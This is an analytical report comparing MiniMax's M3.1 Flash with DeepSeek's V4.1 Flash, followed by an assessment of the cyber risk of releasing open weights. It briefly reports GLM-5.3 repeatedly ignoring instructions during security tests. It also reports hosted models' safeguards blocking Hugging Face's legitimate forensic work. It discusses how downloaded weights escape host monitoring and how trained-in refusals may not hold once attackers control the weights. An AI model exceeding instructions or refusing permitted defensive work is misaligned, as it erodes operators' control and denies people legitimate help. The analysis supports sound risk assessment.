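DeepSeek's model is larger but uses less computation per token. Its design, which DeepSeek calls a causal encoder–decoder, uses 8 billion parameters when reading input, about a third as many as M3.1 Flash. This suits agent tasks, in which a model reads far more than it writes. Its KV cache needs a quarter of the fast chip memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's did.

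DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs somewhat more memory to self-host than M3.1 Flash. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the routed experts are in MXFP4, which averages 4.25 bits per number, and nearly everything else is in 8 bits. Even if all 552 billion parameters were in MXFP4, they would take up 293 GB, compared with 250 GB for M3.1 Flash's files.

For a large company, the licence is probably the biggest difference. DeepSeek's model uses the MIT License, which has none of the extra conditions in MiniMax's, so a company whose product earns more than $20 million a year can use the model without asking permission.

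More companies also sell DeepSeek's model. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (MapleHill Labs, 2026) listed 11 sellers the day after the model's release, while M3.1 Flash had five on the day MiniMax published its weights. The licence may be one reason. Another is that 1017 is only a new set of weights for a model released in September, so hosts already serving the old version had little to change.

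Those new weights raised the model's score from 31.2 to 42.3 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, and from 36.8 to 42.6 on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, according to vLLM's page. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* reported that the update brought the model closer to the frontier. In the summer, more fine-tuning with no change to the architecture had already lifted DeepSeek's small V4-Flash past its larger V4-Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

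A lead of two or three index points can disappear within weeks. The April version of DeepSeek's small model, V4-Flash, scored 34.3 on version 4.3 of the index, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Flash*, so the model has gained about 11 points in six months. MiniMax gained 13 or 14 points between M3 in June and M3.1 Flash in October.

### Results on the same tests

MiniMax and DeepSeek both report results on DeepSWE v1.1, Automation-Bench and CyberGym. DeepSeek leads 77.0% to 73.7% on DeepSWE, the software engineering test. M3.1 Flash leads 62.2 to 60.5 on Automation-Bench, the office workflow test, according to 智东西's *正面硬刚DeepSeek！MiniMax M3.1 Flash发布，输出卷到200+TPS，价格砍到1/2* (2026).

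MiniMax reports that M3.1 Flash scores 82% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software vulnerabilities. According to promotional text in 财经网, M3.1 Flash is stronger than DeepSeek's model in cybersecurity and office workflows but weaker in software engineering. The software engineering claim is more credible than the other two because MiniMax had no reason to understate its model's ability.

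Neither measured gap is strong evidence that one model is better. If the models' results on each task were independent, DeepSWE would need about 1,400 tasks for a 3.3-point gap to be twice its standard error. Automation-Bench has 600 tasks, so each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, which is larger than the gap.

The companies may also have tested under different conditions. DeepSeek (2026) says in its release note that it ran DeepSWE with a harness called mini-swe-v2 and counted single attempts. MiniMax doesn't name a harness in the text of its launch post. Different test conditions could easily account for three points in either direction.

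The choice of harness also matters to customers. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* that DeepSeek had trained V4.1 Flash specifically for different setups of its own program, DeepSeek Harness. The October release note recommends a recent version of that program for the best results. V4.1 Flash may perform less well in other coding tools, just as M3.1 Flash may work best in MiniMax Code.

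MiniMax and DeepSeek both present their models as rivals to the American flagships. In September, DeepSeek's charts put the first version of V4.1 Flash at the top on the same three tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reported that early outside evidence supported the model's value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence. The outside evidence on M3.1 Flash supports the same conclusion.

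Journalists have compared the models directly, but only in small trials. 钛媒体 gave M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek's model two reference pictures and one try each at making an animation of about four seconds, in which an orange cat in silver armour faces a roaring dragon. M3.1 Flash's animation was about the right length and had more movement, but its cat and dragon differed from the pictures. DeepSeek's model kept the characters' appearance, but its animation ran for 6.2 seconds and mostly switched between two compositions.

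### Which one is cheaper?

DeepSeek charges twice as much during peak hours as at other times, while MiniMax charges the same all day. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens, followed by the cost of the 39-call job from the earlier price comparison and the average cost of an Intelligence Index task in October.

| | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek, off-peak | DeepSeek, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
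| New input | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Cached input | $0.015 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| Output | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 39-call job | $0.28 | $0.16 | $0.33 |
| Intelligence Index task | $0.22 | about $0.13 | $0.26 |

M3.1 Flash is about 15% cheaper per task than DeepSeek at peak hours and about 70% more expensive the rest of the time. 钛媒体 reported that M3.1 Flash was cheaper, at $0.22 per task compared with $0.26 for DeepSeek, but Artificial Analysis had calculated the DeepSeek figure at peak prices. DeepSeek's off-peak rates are all half its peak rates, so the same task costs about $0.13 off-peak. The percentages are nearly the same for the 39-call job.

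M3.1 Flash is the cheaper choice only if at least about 70% of a customer's work falls in peak hours. 钛媒体 quoted a joke among users that translates roughly as "Liang in the valley, Yan at the peak", referring to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie. As the joke suggests, it makes sense to use DeepSeek's model off-peak and M3.1 Flash during peak hours.

M3.1 Flash matches DeepSeek's off-peak price, as 雷峰网 noted, but only for new input and output. For cached input, MiniMax charges five times DeepSeek's off-peak rate and two and a half times its peak rate. This difference matters more the more often a job's record is reread. If the 39-call job took 61 smaller calls to process the same new text and produce the same output, it would cost $0.36 on either M3.1 Flash or DeepSeek's model at peak rates. With more calls than that, DeepSeek would be cheaper at any hour.

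Other sellers charge even less for DeepSeek's model. At Relace's 18 October price, the 39-call job would cost no more than $0.16 at any time of day, compared with $0.20 from the cheapest seller of M3.1 Flash on 23 October. InferenceNet also sold DeepSeek's model cheaply, but its copy had a context window of only 262,000 tokens, too small for the job's last call, which has about 500,000.

DeepSeek's service also appears to be faster, though the speed figures come from different testers. Artificial Analysis measured it at 230 tokens a second, while MiniMax reports a median of 170 for M3.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model is wordy, however, writing 210 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 140 million for large open-weight models.

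DeepSeek sells web searches through the same API at $0.75 per 1,000. One search costs as much as 5,000 new input tokens at the off-peak rate, a small price for avoiding a wrong answer from memory on a factual question.

### The other Chinese models

The last column of this table gives each model's score next to M3.1 Flash's on the same test. Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October, so the index scores come from more than one version. The two scores in each row come from the same version, apart from the minor difference between 5.0.1 and 5.0.2.

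| Model and maker | Date (2026) | Weights | Score, with M3.1 Flash's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 17 October | public, MIT License | 45 to 42 or 43, index 4.3.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, Zhipu | in use by late September | reported as public | 38 to 41, wind-power test |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, Alibaba | in use by October | reported as public | 38 to 41, wind-power test |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | 23 October | not confirmed | 47 to 29, index 5.0 |
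| M4, MiniMax | 3 December | promised | 47 to 29, index 5.0 |

The wind-power test is the 43-task one by Plotly and Mila. 钛媒体 ranked GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B and Space Bunny, which also passed 38 tasks, as the best open-weight models on it at the time. Qwen's result is the most striking because its name indicates 27 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as M3.1 Flash. At 4.5 bits each, they would take up about 15 GB, which would fit on a single good graphics card. A company that mainly wants to query its own databases should probably try a model of that size first, but one test of 43 tasks can't show that Qwen would do as well at programming or long office jobs.

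It is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open model. MiniMax's post on M4 cites SemiAnalysis's speed measurements of Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA chips. An outside firm normally needs a model's weights to run such a test, so the weights of the ordinary K3.1 are probably public. The Pro version could be the same model at a higher setting or a separate model whose weights Moonshot has not released.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also costs more, at about $3.50 per task on version 5.0 of the index. That is roughly seven times as much as M3.1 Flash and twice as much as M4. Buyers with millions of simple tasks have little reason to pay for Kimi K3.1 Pro or M4, but M3.1 Flash makes little sense for anyone who wants the highest score from a Chinese model.

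智东西 also reported that M3.1 Flash beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several of MiniMax's tests. The lead over Moonshot was brief, because K3.1 Pro replaced K3 as the Moonshot model to beat four days after M3.1 Flash launched. Ant Group had already released an open Ling-3.1 model on 15 October, according to a 财经网 headline, so at least three Chinese companies released new open models within nine days.

### The gap to the best closed models

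M4 scores 18 points higher than M3.1 Flash on version 5.0 of the index, but Artificial Analysis ranks M4 only 41st among the 99 models in its price class. The leading closed models are therefore even further ahead of M3.1 Flash.

This looks very different from the launch charts, in which M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek's model match or beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The results differ partly because the American companies had already released newer models, and partly because the index includes hard scientific and programming tasks on which cheap models still do badly. The gap may well be much smaller on the kinds of work that MiniMax and DeepSeek chose to show.

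### Why compete on cheap, fast models?

People in the industry give two explanations. One is that Chinese companies are short of computing power and have to make the most of what they have. The other is that they are competing for customers.

In its post on M4, "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints", MiniMax wrote that persistent compute shortages make very large models especially hard to train. It also gave a reason to care about efficient inference during development. Reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30 to 40% of its research computing, and both require a model to generate huge amounts of text, so a model that needs less compute to run also needs less to improve.

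财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reported that investors also feared a shortage of computing power for Chinese models, and that MiniMax responded by pointing to its work on running M4 on Chinese chips. That work solves only part of the problem, because MiniMax did not complete M4's training on Chinese chips, as 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) notes.

The evidence about DeepSeek is less direct. In April, the company reportedly indicated that the price of its larger V4 Pro could fall "sharply" once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were widely available. The source is a newsletter on the site 4o4-ai that relayed social media accounts of a Reuters report. DeepSeek's price list is better evidence. The company doubles its prices at busy hours to move demand to quieter ones, which makes sense only if its servers are full at the peak.

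The second explanation comes mostly from Chinese business journalists. 财新网 described the price cut in its headline on M3.1 Flash as a bid for the value-for-money market, and 刘 had called DeepSeek's September cut a continuation of the price war. They can point to Yan's statements about "extreme value for money" and to the two launches in three days.

The strongest evidence that MiniMax is competing for users on price is that its yuan prices for new input and output, 1 and 4 yuan, exactly match DeepSeek's off-peak prices. The two models differ in size and design, so they are very unlikely to cost the same to run, and MiniMax almost certainly based its prices on DeepSeek's. The free access on several platforms also fits competition for users much better than a shortage of chips.

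Both companies have reasons to want high usage figures. MiniMax has public shareholders. DeepSeek was reportedly seeking 50 billion yuan from investors at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan and considering a stock market listing, though 刘 noted that DeepSeek had not commented on either report. Tencent, DeepSeek's largest outside investor, had put in about 10 billion yuan and offered the new model in its own coding products.

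A shortage of computing power can't explain low prices by itself, because a seller with too few servers would normally charge more. To some extent, DeepSeek has done so. According to 4o4-ai, V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output in April. V4.1 Flash, which has nearly twice as many parameters, costs $0.60 for output off-peak and $1.20 at peak. The "price war" has mainly been over cached input, for which DeepSeek cut its price by 60% in September. DeepSeek's own costs for cached input had also fallen, because the new model's KV cache is much smaller.

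Scarce chips are a good reason to design models that need less memory and arithmetic, and both companies have clearly done that. Competition better explains why they pass the savings on to customers so quickly and, in MiniMax's case, why it chose its exact price.

MiniMax built the much larger and more expensive M4 under the constraints it describes, so neither explanation means that Chinese companies have settled for cheap models. 财新网 reported that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% the day after the M4 launch.

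## Does its cybersecurity skill make the open release riskier?

M3.1 Flash's cybersecurity skill probably makes the open release somewhat riskier, but no published test measures by how much. MiniMax reports that the model scores 82% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Attackers and defenders both need that skill, but reproducing a flaw is only one step in an attack. MiniMax's launch post doesn't mention any safety testing, and the company can't monitor people who run the downloaded weights. However, comparable models were already available for download, and no public report seems to connect M3.1 Flash with an attack.

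### What CyberGym measures

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Google's automated testing service found the flaws, and developers fixed each one at least three months before it was added to the test.

For each flaw, the model gets a description, typically about 24 words long, and the program's source code from before the fix. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program and try again. The input must crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one. If both versions crash, the model has triggered a different flaw. The score is the percentage of flaws that the model reproduces.

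The task is hard for people too. Half of the programs have more than 387,000 lines of code, and human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-5 did best, reproducing 22% of the flaws. If MiniMax used all 1,507 flaws, M3.1 Flash reproduced about 1,236 of them.

The test has four difficulty levels:

| Level | What the model gets |
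|---|---|
| 0 | the source code |
| 1 (standard) | the source code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | the same, plus a record of where the program crashes |
| 3 | the same, plus the developers' fix |

The level makes a large difference: GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. MiniMax didn't specify a level in its launch post, so the 82% is presumably for level 1. It also didn't say how many attempts the model had. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses, at least one succeeded on 18.4% of the flaws, nearly twice the best result from a single harness.

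Contamination is harder to rule out for M3.1 Flash than for the models of 2025. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, and found no significant difference. The newest flaw in the test dates from April 2025, so public information about all of them could be in the training data of a model released in October 2026. The same check therefore can't rule out that M3.1 Flash memorised some of them, though this isn't evidence that it did.

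### What 82% means for real systems

M3.1 Flash scored 82% on CyberGym, which gives the model a description of each flaw and the source code. A real attacker would usually have to find a flaw first, turn a crash into a working attack, reach a computer that still has the flaw, and avoid detection. The standard test covers none of these steps, so the score doesn't mean that the model could break into 82% of computer systems. The test is also mostly limited to memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it leaves out websites, phone apps and faults in a program's logic.

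Nobody defends the programs in CyberGym either, although RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of attacking skill should include active defenders. For defensive work, the UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

But the score is relevant to real software. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without any description to guide them. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, for a total of 25 after removing duplicates. GPT-5 had also scored higher on the benchmark, with 22% to GPT-4.1's 9%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but since both found new flaws, a model that scores 82% probably can too.

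*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, uses 920 real flaws to test whether a model can find a flaw, demonstrate it and write a fix. It would measure the model's cybersecurity skill more fully, but MiniMax's launch post doesn't include a result for it.

The post reports that MiniMax's internal security experts evaluated the model in depth and found that it performed strongly in code auditing, patching vulnerabilities, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), malware analysis and reverse engineering. All of these skills except patching can be used for attack as well as defense. MiniMax didn't publish the tasks, the scores or any comparison with other models, so outsiders can't check this assessment.

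### How it compares with other models

MiniMax calls M3.1 Flash's ability to find and validate flaws "leading", but the text of its post gives no other model's CyberGym score. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* claims that its specialised security model beat Mythos, Gemini and GPT on CyberGym. Microsoft's model was working inside a larger security system, so its result isn't directly comparable with that of a model working alone.

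Outside evaluators have tested two other Chinese models on tasks closer to a full attack. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute assessed one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete working exploit for a given flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

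In October, the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also called Z.AI). The model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This is also a risk for the model's own users, because a security team needs to know that an agent will stay within the systems it has permission to test.

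M3.1 Flash and M3 seem to have had no similar outside evaluation. The results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can't substitute for one, because models with similar general ability can differ a lot in security work. CAISI or Irregular could run its existing tests on M3.1 Flash without MiniMax's help, since the weights are public.

### What MiniMax has published about safety

MiniMax's launch post doesn't report any safety testing, assess how people might misuse the model or describe safeguards against misuse. It presents the model's security skills only as a selling point. The company may have tested for misuse without mentioning it there, but customers and researchers can't judge results they haven't seen.

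MiniMax had a good opportunity to look for misuse before it released the weights, because Space Bunny, the early version, ran as a hosted service for almost four weeks. The launch post doesn't mention whether anyone used it for attacks or whether MiniMax checked.

The company was more cautious with M4 in December. According to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), it weakened the public model's attack capabilities and kept a separate model, MIM, for internal use, with access only for vetted researchers. CoinLab mainly covers cryptocurrency, so its account deserves some caution. But MiniMax published a post in November about an internal model's code-breaking research. It is also withholding M4's weights until it finishes safety evaluations, a condition it didn't announce for M3.1 Flash.

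The different treatment of M4 shows that MiniMax sees cybersecurity skill as a possible reason to hold something back from a public release. It doesn't show that MiniMax was careless in October, because a company can reasonably take more precautions with a stronger model.

### Why hosted models are easier to control

When a company hosts a model, every request goes through its servers, so the company can look for signs of misuse, close accounts, add safeguards and withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail about what their users had done.

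A host can also give different customers different access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets Anthropic offer more security help to a hospital's security team than to an anonymous customer, and change either customer's access later.

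None of this works for downloaded weights. MiniMax can close an account on its own service, but someone running M3.1 Flash on their own machines doesn't need an account and sends MiniMax no requests to monitor. MiniMax also couldn't open access gradually after 23 October, because anyone could download the files. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

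Safeguards trained into the model are less reliable too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that measures such as filtering training data and training a model to refuse harmful requests may slow misuse only temporarily when attackers control the weights. The licence's prohibitions help even less, because someone prepared to commit a serious crime is unlikely to worry about breaking a software licence.

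Many people will still use M3.1 Flash through a host, because running the full model takes expensive hardware. Hosts can monitor and ban their customers, as Anthropic does, but whether they do depends on their policies. A determined group can also rent the hardware and run the model itself.

Control over hosted models is also far from complete. Banned users can try to return under another name, and people resell access illegally. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that a host can see misuse only of its own service. Anthropic's figures therefore exclude misuse elsewhere, including any by skilled attackers who may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

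### How much risk does one more open model add?

The best evidence for concern is a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen this rise since September. Attackers were combining automated tools designed for security testing with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The NCSC said this made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

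M3.1 Flash is a cheap, capable open model, but Martin's article doesn't name it or any other MiniMax model. The release of its weights on 23 October can't have started the rise, which began in September. The weights could have contributed later, but there is no public evidence that they did.

One reply to the concern is that the attacks weren't new. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were novel, that the tools' activity was noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples included forgotten keys and unprotected APIs. CyberGym doesn't test for these, so M3.1 Flash's 82% score is weak evidence of how useful the model would be in such attacks.

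Familiar attacks can still do a lot of damage. Many organisations have old weaknesses that nobody has exploited because finding them took too much skilled work. A cheap model makes that search affordable, even if it never discovers a new kind of attack. The NCSC's finding is therefore a good reason to fix known weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't justify dismissing the risk from cheap models.

Defenders gain the same tools, and they can sometimes use an open model for work that a hosted model's safeguards would block. After an attack on Hugging Face, the site's team tried to analyse the evidence with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the models' safeguards kept blocking the work. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an earlier open model from Zhipu, on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, according to Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point*.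 M3.1 Flash could be useful in the same way.

AI is also helping developers fix flaws before attackers use them. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only the computers that install it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. Attackers may therefore gain more from an open model even though defenders can use it too.

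The most convincing reply is that comparable weights were already public. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 had been downloadable for six days, and DeepSeek had also promoted that line of models with CyberGym results. Withholding M3.1 Flash would therefore have done little to stop an attacker who wanted a cheap, capable model, unless it is much better at attacks than its rivals, which no outside test has measured.

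This argument is limited because every developer can make it by pointing to the others' models. If each new open model is slightly better at cyberattacks than the last, no single release adds much risk, but a year of releases can add a lot.
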